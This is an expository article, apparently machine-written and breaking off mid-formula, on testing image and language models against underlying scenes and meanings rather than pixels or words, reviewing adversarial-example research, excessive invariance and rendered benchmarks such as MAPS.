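# Testing AI models on the objects and meanings behind images and words

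## What lies behind an image or a sentence

Developers and researchers usually test an AI model by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with answers they already consider correct. A vision model receives images as grids of numbers, and a language model receives text as a string of words or parts of words. In most tests, testers describe the inputs as pixels or words. They can also describe each input by what produced it, which is the physical scene in front of the camera for an image and the writer's meaning for a text.

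Two photographs of the same mug can have very different pixel values. If someone photographs a white mug on a dark table from both sides, the handle might be in view from the left but hidden behind the body of the mug from the right. Similarly, a traveller who wants a taxi to the airport at six the next morning might write "Book me a taxi to the airport for 6 a.m. tomorrow", "Could you get me a cab to the airport tomorrow, six in the morning?", or "I have a flight tomorrow and need a taxi at 6 a.m." All three messages call for the same booking. Changing one word in the first message gives "Book me a taxi from the airport for 6 a.m. tomorrow", which calls for a different booking.

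### Terms and notation

The pixels or words that a model receives are the surface form, written x. The scene or meaning that gave rise to them is the underlying representation, written z. Between them lies a generating process g, such as a camera or a person choosing words, so that

x = g(z).

The notation is common in work on recovering hidden sources from observed data. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses it for images, where z stands for the factors that generated them. A test also needs a correct answer, y(z), which depends on the scene or meaning and on the tester's question.

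| Symbol | Name | Photograph of a mug | Request for a taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | underlying representation | the mug's shape and glaze, the lamp, the position of the camera | the ride the traveller wants, and the traveller's way of putting things |
| g | generating process | the camera | the choice of words |
| x | surface form | the pixels | the words |
| y(z) | correct answer | "mug" | a taxi to the airport at 6 a.m. |

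The answer is y(z), not y(x), because different scenes can produce the same image. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004), a review of research on human vision, gives the example of cylinders with different curvatures, which can look identical from suitable angles. Zimmermann and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that their g never sends two values of z to the same x. But with a real camera, different scenes can produce the same image, and people can use the same words to request different things. When two values of z share one x but have different answers, no model can get both right from x alone, so a fair test has to leave such cases out or allow for them in the scoring.

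Parts of z may affect the surface form without affecting the answer. Engineers call these nuisance factors. Write z as a pair (s, n), where s is what the question is about and n is everything else. Then n is a nuisance factor if changing it to n′ changes the input but leaves the answer alone:

g(s, n) ≠ g(s, n′), while y(s, n) = y(s, n′).

Whether something is a nuisance factor depends on the question. The direction of the lamp is a nuisance factor for "What object is this?" but not for "Where is the light coming from?"

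Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, instead define a nuisance statistically, as a random variable n that affects the input x but has zero mutual information with the answer y, I(y; n) = 0. Knowing n therefore does not reduce uncertainty about y. They prove that if the answers come from a discrete set, every input can be written as a function of its answer and a nuisance, x = f(y, n), with n independent of y. The proof guarantees only that such an n exists, not that n is something a person would recognise, such as the height of a lamp.

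The statistical definition also depends on the data. If most photographs of cows show grass, grass carries information about the label "cow", and the background no longer counts as a nuisance under this definition. The definition in terms of changes is more useful for testing, because a tester who controls the scene can swap the grass for sand and know that the right answer is still "cow".

### From a scene to pixels

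A photograph records light that the sun or a lamp emitted and that reached the sensor after objects in the scene reflected, transmitted or absorbed part of it. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes pixels as measurements of light that has interacted with the geometry of a scene. A renderer is software that computes such an image from a numerical description of a scene. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) treats the renderer as a function with four groups of inputs: shape, camera, material and lighting. Together, these scene parameters make up z.

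Shape often takes the form of a mesh, a set of points in space that edges join into small flat triangles. To colour one pixel, the renderer projects the triangles onto the plane of the image, finds those that cover the pixel, and keeps the one nearest the camera. This step explains the missing handle in the second photograph of the mug: triangles belonging to the body cover the same pixels and lie closer. The renderer then works out where in the chosen triangle the pixel falls, as a weighted average of the three corners, and uses the weights to blend the material and the surface direction at those corners. A reflection model turns the result into a colour. The Lambertian model, for matt surfaces, is

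brightness = a · L · max(0, cos θ),

where a is the share of light that the surface reflects, L is the strength of the lamp, and θ is the angle between the lamp and the perpendicular to the surface. If the lamp shines straight onto a patch of the mug, cos θ is 1. If someone moves the lamp round by 60 degrees, cos θ falls to 0.5 and the patch loses half its brightness, with the same mug and the same glaze.

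This recipe follows only light that travels from lamp to surface to camera. Global illumination methods also account for light that bounces between surfaces. Photorealistic images need this, but it takes longer to compute. The surroundings can strongly affect how shiny materials look. Kersten and colleagues note that polished silver produces drastically different images in different environments, and that quite different materials can produce the same image.

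A test normally varies only some of the scene parameters. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) holds the object fixed and varies nine: four for the camera (two angles, distance and roll), three for the light (two angles and power) and two for the background colour. All nine are nuisance factors because the question is always what the object is. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests how models judge materials, so the roughness or metallic quality of a surface is part of the question, while lighting and the object's shape are nuisance factors.

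A factor such as camera distance may also be a nuisance only within limits. Galella and colleagues found five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train and a chain, that none of three reference models could recognise in any view tested. Even at the closest camera distance in the search, these objects covered very few pixels. When the researchers moved the camera closer still, one of the models recognised all five. Distance does not change what an object is, but from far enough away the image no longer contains enough detail for anyone to identify it.

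### From an intention to words

In language, the part of z that matters is the intent, what a speaker or writer wants to convey or obtain. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) did most to separate intent from the words themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and held that speaker meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends. "Could you close the door?" is phrased as a question about ability, but the speaker normally wants the door shut. A hearer who answers "Yes" and stays seated has understood the sentence but missed the request. The traveller's "Could you get me a cab" is also a request phrased as a question about ability.

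In Grice's account, the intention has several layers. Suppose a driver flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off. She also intends him to recognise that she wants him to believe this, and to treat that as part of his reason for believing it. Words are one of several ways to do this.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, shows that speakers can mean something quite different from what they say. In one example, a speaker is asked how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and replies that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but might mean that he is the sort of person to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Even the literal content can depend on more than the words. To know what someone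 has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer has to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool.

According to Grice, hearers work out what is left unsaid by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. If a driver mentions being low on petrol and a passenger replies that there is a station round the corner, the driver can infer that the passenger thinks it is open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. The third taxi message relies on the same kind of inference, because it mentions a flight but gives no destination for the taxi.

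The parallel with cameras is limited because no equation turns an intent into a sentence, and two people with the same intent will phrase it differently. The form x = g(z) still works if z includes the choice of phrasing, just as it includes the lighting for the mug. A harder problem is that nobody can measure an intent the way they can measure the height of a lamp, so a tester has to choose the intent first and then produce words for it, or ask people what they meant. Philosophers still dispute how much of working out meaning from words follows linguistic rules and how much takes general reasoning about the speaker. A test can stay neutral on this if its makers know what the speaker intended.

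### Benchmarks and pixel-distance limits

An ordinary benchmark is a collection of photographs or texts, each with a correct label but usually without a full record of z. A model's score is the share of items it gets right. The usual statistical idealisation treats the items as pairs (x, y) of surface form and label, drawn at random from an unknown distribution. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, is one such benchmark. Galella and colleagues object that its photographs tie an object's identity to its background, viewpoint, lighting and scale. This objection is central to the case for testing on z.

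Researchers have also altered x on purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a "hardly perceptible" change, which they computed by maximising the network's error. An input with such a change is an adversarial example. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, state the standard version as a search: find the image x′ to which the model gives the highest probability of some chosen wrong answer, subject to

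‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

The bound ε limits pixel distance, and Liu and colleagues call the set of images within it a pixel norm-ball. The double bars stand for a measure of difference, such as the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value, or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes adversarial examples in terms of a very small distance between x and its altered copy.

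In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain why tiny changes to an image can have such large effects. Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, shifts the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with n. With ε = 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), the shift is about 10.5.

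Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the slope of the network's error at each pixel used in place of the weights. A change of 0.007 per pixel, which in their setup matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified a photograph. On images of handwritten digits, a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel gave one simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

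The pixel-distance limit lets researchers assume that y has not changed. If no pixel changes visibly, a picture of a mug is still a picture of a mug, and researchers can know this without modeling mugs or lamps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity is attractive for research. But distance in pixels is a poor guide to distance between scenes. Liu and colleagues changed the lighting or the shape of rendered objects and produced images that still looked natural at a maximum-norm distance of about 0.82, more than a hundred times the 0.007 that was enough to fool GoogLeNet. A limit of 0.007 would exclude the second photograph of the mug but allow noise patterns that correspond to no real change in light, object or camera.

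Text has the same mismatch, since replacing "to" with "from" in a taxi request is a tiny edit that reverses the direction of the trip. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) therefore examines whether networks are also vulnerable to changes in z, here the physical parameters that define a 3D scene.

### Inferring causes, and two meanings of "latent"

The idea that perception means working back from an image to its causes is much older than neural networks. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that images on the retina are ambiguous and that the visual system interprets them by unconscious inference, using built-in knowledge of scenes and of how images form. Kersten and colleagues

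 express this in terms of probability, with the plausibility of a scene given an image proportional to how likely the scene is to produce that image, multiplied by how common such scenes are. *Analysis by Synthesis* (Bever and Poeppel, 2010) traces a related approach, for both language and vision, to the 1950s. In analysis by synthesis, a perceiver guesses a cause, works out what it would produce, and compares the result with the input. *Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) describes a computer vision system in which simple cues in tree bark suggest a face, and a fuller model of how faces and trees generate images then rejects the suggestion. The paper adds that inference about causes need not work this way.

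Kersten and colleagues separate an external generative model, which describes how scenes cause images, from an internal one, which a perceiver may use to check its guesses. In testing, g and z are external. z is a fact about the world or the speaker and would be the same if no AI model existed. A model might give the right answer even if nothing inside it resembles g, and a tester doesn't need to decide whether anything does to score the answer.

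This distinction is easy to lose sight of because researchers use the word "latent" for things on both sides of it. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a "latent parameter" is an input to a renderer, so it belongs to z. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey of language models, use "latent space" for a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. The letter z also has more than one meaning. In Achille and Soatto's paper, it stands for the representation that a network learns from x.

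Zimmermann and colleagues write f(x) for what a trained network computes from an image x, and z for the factors behind the image. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a common training method yields an f(x) that matches z up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. To state this result and check it on rendered images, they had to define z independently of the network.

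## Why test on objects and meanings instead of pixels and words

A 10-degree turn of a mug is the same whichever camera records it, but the pixel distance between the photographs before and after the turn depends on the camera. If a second camera has twice as many pixels along each side, four pixels cover the area that one covered before, and each changes by roughly as much as that one did. The sum of the squared changes is then about four times as large, so the Euclidean distance roughly doubles. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies the distance by 255.

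The main argument for stating tests over z is that changes in z are more intrinsic than changes in x. A quantity is intrinsic if it belongs to the thing itself and does not depend on how someone encodes it. The word has a long history in vision research. *The perception of shading and reflectance* (Adelson and Pentland, 1996) uses "intrinsic images", a term from 1978, for images that represent physical properties of a scene, such as how much light each surface reflects. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* also describes the scene parameters it alters as intrinsic.

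Pixel distance can be large even when a scene has barely moved. For example, an artificial image of 100 by 100 pixels might be filled with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the camera moves sideways enough to shift the pattern by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. All 10,000 values change by 1, so the Euclidean distance is √10,000 = 100, the maximum for images of this size. Shifting the pattern by another pixel restores the original image, and the distance falls to 0. If the stripes were ten pixels wide, a one-pixel shift would change only 1,000 pixels, and the distance would be about 32.

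Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, but for most images the shift is a large change by any of the usual pixel measures. Large changes in content can also produce small pixel distances. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original. When they instead add random noise at the same distance, people cannot see it, so any limit on Euclidean distance that allows the noise also allows the pineapple.

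The nearest equivalent of pixel distance in text is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. Adding the single word "not" to "I will need the taxi tomorrow" reverses its meaning. A French translation of the original sentence would keep the meaning but replace every word.

### Average and worst-case error

To turn the argument into a test, a tester needs a way to score the model. Let f be the model and let the loss ℓ compare its answer with the correct one, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) gives the standard definitions for inputs and labels: the expected risk is the average loss over the data distribution, and the worst-case risk is the largest loss on anything that distribution can produce. Over z, they become

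average error = E_{z∼P} [ ℓ( f(g(z)), y(z) ) ]

worst-case error = max_{z∈A} ℓ( f(g(z)), y(z) )

where P is a probability distribution over scenes or meanings, E is the average under it, and A is the set of scenes or meanings that the tester allows. Suppose a tester photographs a mug from 360 directions, one degree apart, and the model fails on 18 of them. If all directions count equally, the average error is 18/360, or 5%. The worst-case error is 1. If the camera in a particular kitchen nearly always faces the mug from one of the 18 bad directions, the average error there is close to 100%, and the worst-case error is still 1.

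The maximum is hard to compute when z varies continuously. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced rotations between 0 and 90 degrees. Even if the model is right at every angle tried, it could still be wrong at an angle between two of them. A search can therefore show that the worst-case error is high, but showing that it is low requires a proof that covers every angle in the range.

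The usual worst-case error for pixels, unlike the one above, holds the correct answer fixed. In Tramèr and colleagues' formulation, an attacker can add any change Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε to an image x, and the model fails if f(x + Δ) ≠ y, where y is the label of the original image. In the version over z, the correct answer y(z) depends on the scene. If A includes scenes in which a bowl has replaced the mug, a model that keeps answering "mug" is wrong on those scenes.

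*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives another measure, the length of the smallest change r in z for which f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(g(z)). A larger value means that the model's answer is more stable. But the formula doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it also penalizes a model that correctly changes its answer when a mug becomes a bowl. It measures robustness only if r changes nothing but the nuisance factors.

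### Models that ignore changes that matter

A good test must check that the model's answer stays the same when only nuisance factors change, and that it changes when the correct answer does. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows why stability alone is worth little, using the example of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Such a classifier is useless, even though it is perfectly robust because no attacker can change its answer.

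Suppose the model is right about z, and a tester changes z to z′. The model can then go wrong in two ways:

| | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too sensitive | stays the same | changes |
| Too invariant | changes | stays the same |

Jacobsen and colleagues call inputs that exploit excessive invariance invariance-based adversarial examples. Adversarial examples in the usual sense exploit excessive sensitivity.

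Testing for only one kind of mistake can miss the other. Jacobsen and colleagues built an artificial task with points in 500 dimensions, each on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. Theirs measured the distance from the centre but ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates, and still got nearly 100% on ordinary test data. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere so that more of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still places it on the inner sphere. A tester who looked only for excessive sensitivity would have found no mistakes when testing points on the inner sphere.

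Tramèr and colleagues found that training against pixel changes can make excessive invariance worse. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each image, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then made the original look more like it within a limit on pixel changes. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. With a maximum change of 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of 100 images. One of the researchers, altering images by hand under the same limit, succeeded on 88% of 50.

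They then tested a model by Zhang and colleagues (2019) on these images. The model came with a mathematical proof that it would label at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, its labels matched people's on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model will keep giving the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images.

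When images were altered by up to 0.3 per pixel in ways that changed people's answers, an ordinary network without any defence agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 never did. Agreement fell as the researchers trained networks against larger changes, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than those with no defence.

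Suppose the nearest image that people would call a 5 lies at a distance ε* from some image of a 3. If developers train a model to answer "3" everywhere within a distance larger than ε*, they train it to get that 5 wrong. If they choose a smaller distance, the model may still fail on images further away that people would call a 3, such as the same digit shifted by a few pixels. A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it put every image with the same correct label closer than every image with a different one. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task of labeling images, because anyone who had it could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

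A tester who starts from z does not need such a measure. They choose a 5, or a mug, before producing the image, so they already know the correct label. By controlling the scene, they can produce images whose pixels differ greatly and still know the label, whereas a pixel-distance limit only covers images close to one already labeled.

MNIST is a narrow basis for conclusions about vision in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large pixel changes, and their evidence from photographs consists of illustrations like the pineapple. MNIST digits are also unusually uniform. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and a model that relies on such clues can score well while ignoring the digit's shape. Models agreed with people more often when the researchers also rotated and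 shifted the digits during training, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) develops a related method that trains on worst cases generated by a model of how images naturally vary.

### Attackers who ignore pixel limits

Researchers often justify pixel-distance limits on security grounds, arguing that an attacker would want to fool a model without anyone noticing. Gilmer and colleagues found this justification weak. In the papers they surveyed, the attacker nearly always receives a random image and may change it only within a fixed pixel distance. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original.

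The attackers they did find have more freedom. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers must still be able to follow the match, but they will put up with cropping or an added border. Spammers don't start from anyone else's image and can write whatever they like, as long as it delivers the advertisement. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face may not care what the fake looks like to people.

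In a common example from this literature, an attacker puts subtle marks on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also get knocked over by accident, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

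They also tested one of the strongest defences on MNIST against an attacker who could change the image in any way that kept the digit recognisable. Changing only the background, away from the digit's strokes, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused a mistake, after a median of six attempts. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) notes that robustness to limited pixel changes does not imply robustness to meaningful changes that alter pixels a great deal.

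The illegal streamer can choose any z′ for which y(z′) = y(z), where y(z) is the match the video shows, so it is natural to describe what such an attacker can do in terms of z. Not every test over z is a security test, since z can include things most attackers can't change, such as the position of the sun. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from a real system and the people who might attack it, and the set A needs the same kind of justification. They also call their own examples sketches rather than full analyses of any particular threat.

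### How many degrees equal one centimetre?

Someone also has to choose the coordinates of z. If a mug can both turn and slide, a tester who wants to limit the total change has to decide how much turning counts as much as a given amount of sliding. *Distance Metrics on the Rigid-Body Motions with Applications to Mechanism Design* proves that geometry alone does not determine the answer. Physical space has no natural unit of length, so any distance that combines turning and sliding depends on a choice of scale.

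Di Gregorio (2023), in *Metrics proposed for measuring the distance between two rigid-body poses*, reviews the common formula

distance = √(c₁ · angle² + c₂ · shift²)

and calls it "intrinsically arbitrary", because someone has to pick c₁ and c₂. In one standard check, a flat square with sides of length 1 either turns by 5 degrees (0.0873 radians) or moves away by 6.164 units. Any sensible measure should make the move much larger than the turn. But if c₁ is about 5,000 times c₂, the formula makes them equal.

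A good answer for rigid objects is to measure how far the object's own points travel. If a mug turns 10 degrees about its vertical axis, a point on its wall 4 cm from the axis moves 2 × 4 × sin 5°, or about 0.7 cm, so for that point the turn is equivalent to a 0.7 cm slide. The tip of the handle, 7 cm from the axis, moves about 1.2 cm. *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance* (Brégier, Devernay and colleagues, 2016) combines such displacements over the whole object, which removes the need for c₁ and c₂. Its distance also accounts for symmetry. Turning a round candlestick about its axis moves every point off the axis, but the candlestick looks the same afterward, so the distance is 0.

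Testers still have to choose between the average displacement, the largest displacement, and the average squared displacement. The method also doesn't apply to lamps or glazes. Testers can often avoid the problem by setting a separate range for each factor, such as a turn of at most 10 degrees and a lamp at most 20% dimmer. Restating the ranges in radians or inches leaves the same scenes in A, so the worst-case error stays the same.

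Average error needs more care, because "evenly spread" means different things in different coordinates. If a tester draws a lamp's angle above the horizon evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, the lamp will be above 60 degrees a third of the time. This falls to about 13% if the tester spreads lamps evenly over the area of a dome. The tester has to justify the distribution P by the inputs the model will receive in use, and report P with the score.

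Changes that aren't geometric are harder to measure in units. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proves that predictions stay stable over certain changes in colour, style, texture and background, but notes that such changes lack a standard quantitative ground truth. Part of its evaluation therefore relies on inspecting examples, such as a samosa that the model classifies as gyoza, a kind of dumpling, as it becomes rounder. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead sets the scale from data, by finding the images most similar to a given image and allowing larger changes in the directions in which those neighbours vary more. This suits changes such as a lesion in an X-ray growing slightly, but it makes the measure depend on which images the data contain. If z comes from a learned generator, even its coordinates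 may not be unique.

For a taxi request, nobody needs a unit of meaning. A tester has to decide only whether two messages call for the same booking.

### Different scenes behind one image

The argument from encoding also assumes that a change in z leaves some trace in x, but it may leave none. Adelson and Pentland imagine a workshop that has to build a scene matching a given picture of grey patches. At their invented prices, a painter can paint the patches on a flat sheet for $193, a lighting designer can project them with nine spotlights for $278, and a sheet-metal worker can, for $155, bend metal until the shading looks right from one viewpoint. People looking at the picture instead see a sheet with painted stripes, folded into a zigzag, which the workshop could make for $47 if the specialists worked together.

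Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, prove that for some scenes no amount of cleverness will help. A bas-relief is a sculpture that artists have flattened but that seems to have full depth from the front. Let d(u, v) be the depth of a surface behind the point (u, v) of the image. For any numbers μ and ν and any positive λ, the surface with depth

λ · d(u, v) + μu + νv

can produce exactly the same image, shadows included, if its shade and the direction of the light change to match. With μ = ν = 0 and λ below 1, this is an ordinary flattened relief. The proof assumes matt surfaces, distant lamps and a view without perspective. Under these conditions the two surfaces have identical sets of possible images, and no recognition algorithm can tell them apart, however many lamps one tries.

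Small movements don't help either. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered flattened, normal and stretched versions of the same head, turned by 7, 5 and 3.5 degrees respectively, and the three images looked nearly identical. A tester who asked a model how many degrees the head had turned would be grading it on an answer the image doesn't contain.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the question and on the error formula. If the question is whether the image shows a head, all three versions have the same answer and the ambiguity is harmless. If two scenes share an image but have different answers, and P gives them probabilities of 3% and 1%, every model that gives one fixed answer per image has an average error of at least 1%. If A contains both scenes, the worst-case error is 1 for every such model, so the test cannot distinguish good models from bad ones. To avoid this, testers can restrict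 A, narrow the question, or supply more views. Under perspective, two images taken from sufficiently different positions can be enough to recover the shape of a rigid object.

### What reaches the model

The model receives only x, so two testers who produce the same images and the same correct answers have run the same test, even if one moved a lamp and the other edited pixels. The model receives neither a description of the objects nor a pixel distance, because it gets one image at a time, without the original for comparison. Testers use both kinds of description to decide which images to include and what the right answers are.

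The tester can also treat the generating process and the model as a single function, f(g(z)), and study how its output changes with z. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* does this with a renderer, holding the object's shape and class fixed. Mohapatra and colleagues use simpler operations on existing images, such as rotation or colour shifts. They write each operation as extra layers in front of the network, so the combined network's input is an angle or a hue shift. Existing proof methods for pixel changes can then work on the angle directly.

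The extra layers let Mohapatra and colleagues guarantee that the model is stable over ranges roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than they could without them. Without the layers, one has to prove that the model is stable for every image within a pixel distance large enough to include the rotated picture, and almost none of those images are rotations.

The score still depends on the encoding, though. If the mug is only five pixels wide, a 10-degree turn may hardly change the image, so a poor result could be due to the camera, the model or both. To find out which, a tester can keep z fixed and change g, for instance by raising the resolution.

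Some attackers do control pixels directly, such as someone who uploads an image file. Their changes need not correspond to any change in the lighting or camera. Mohapatra and colleagues' framework covers this case, because if each parameter is the change to one pixel, the distance between parameters is ordinary pixel distance. In the notation used here, z then includes the edits to the file as well as the scene, and A sets how far the edits may go.

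Such attacks are a reason to keep pixel-level tests as well. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion that a model is easier to attack if it makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs. He argued that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it on other models. The method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* picks out a set of images with zero volume, but these images fool most undefended models with very high probability. A test that averages over natural scenes would almost never include one of them.

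## Rendering images from controlled 3D scenes

To estimate a model's average error over z, a tester needs many scenes with a correct answer for each, and can create them with a renderer. The tester chooses 3D objects with known names and decides which scene parameters to vary and how far. They then draw values for those parameters, render an image from each set of values, and score the model's answers. Because the tester records every value, they can work out which parameters the failures depend on.

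Galella and colleagues built MAPS for this purpose. It contains 2,618 meshes from 560 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, along with software that renders new images of them in Blender, a free 3D graphics program.

### Choosing objects and ranges

Galella and colleagues searched Sketchfab, an online library of 3D models, by hand for meshes for each of the 1,000 classes. They considered at most eight models per class, all photorealistic, and excluded AI-generated ones. They inspected the models, removed display stands and scenery, and split up files that held several objects. The selection depends on what artists upload. MAPS covers at least 80% of ImageNet's classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals, mainly because it includes just five of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds.

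The objects also need a common size. Otherwise, a camera four metres away would show a fireboat's hull from close up and a thimble as a speck. Galella and colleagues centred each mesh and scaled it so that its farthest point lies 0.5 units from the centre. They then set these ranges:

| Part of the scene | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | angle around the object | 0–360° |
| | vertical angle | 0–180° |
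| | distance | 1–8 units |
| | roll | 0–360° |
| Lamp | angle around the object | 0–360° |
| | vertical angle | 0–180° |
| | power | 0.1–1 |
| Background | hue | 0–360° |
| | saturation | 0–1 |

Each scene has one object, with its original materials, and one lamp. The camera's orientation and its distance from the object vary widely. The camera can be upside down, and an object eight units away appears about a quarter as wide as it would at two units, so it covers about a sixteenth as many pixels.

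### Drawing the values independently

In photographs, scene factors are often correlated. Suppose photographers mostly take distant pictures of cows on grass and close-up pictures of cows in barns, so that grass and distance have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that a model does worse as distance increases, with a correlation of −0.6, and that the background has no effect on its performance. Performance will still have a correlation of 0.8 × −0.6 = −0.48 with grass, and someone who looked only at backgrounds could conclude that grass makes the model perform worse.

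Statistical methods can correct for this if someone has recorded the distance in every photograph, but usually nobody has. The correction also becomes unreliable as the correlation approaches 1, because hardly any photographs then show a distant cow without grass. If a tester picks the background and the distance at random, independently of each other, their correlation is close to 0 and the false effect of grass disappears. This also protects against factors the tester didn't think of, as long as they stay fixed or vary independently of the ones under study.

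One way to make factors independent is to render every combination of them. *PUG* (2023), by researchers at Meta and in Montreal, does this with the Unreal Engine, a video game engine. Its PUG:Animals set combines 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for 215,040 images. If a model recognises the elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the change of background caused the failure. The researchers trained a network on 50 of the backgrounds until it was more than 99% accurate on the training images. It was about 80% accurate on the same animals in front of the other 14 backgrounds, and much less accurate when they trained it on only 30 backgrounds.

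Rendering every combination is practical only if each parameter has few values. With nine parameters and ten values each, a tester would need a billion images per mesh. Galella and colleagues instead rendered 5,000 images per mesh using Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each parameter's range into 5,000 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles each of the nine lists of values separately. The first image uses the first value in each list, the second image uses the second, and so on. The images cover each parameter's range evenly, with almost no correlation between parameters.

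The closest predecessor of MAPS is PUG:ImageNet, which has 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. It varies size and texture, which the MAPS software doesn't yet do, but its images are pre-rendered, so a tester can't request a view halfway between two of them. Older controlled sets such as CLEVR show simple shapes. ObjectNet has more realistic images, photographs with varied viewpoints and backgrounds, but a tester can't change one factor while holding the others fixed.

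### From scores to causes

Accuracy records only whether an answer was right, so it can't show that a model came close to failing. Galella and colleagues used a finer measure, the decision margin. An image classifier computes a raw score for every class and answers with the class that has the highest score. If h_i(x) is the score for class i and c is the correct class, the margin is

m(z) = h_c(g(z)) − max_{i≠c} h_i(g(z)).

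The margin is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. For example, a classifier might give an image of a strawberry a score of 9 for "strawberry" and 7 for its next choice, "fig", which makes the margin 2. If a brighter lamp raises every score by 3, the margin is still 2 and the model still answers "strawberry". If moving the camera away lowers the score for "strawberry" to 6 and leaves "fig" at 7, the margin is −1 and the model answers "fig".

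For each model and mesh, they then fitted a linear regression,

m = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_k z_k + error,

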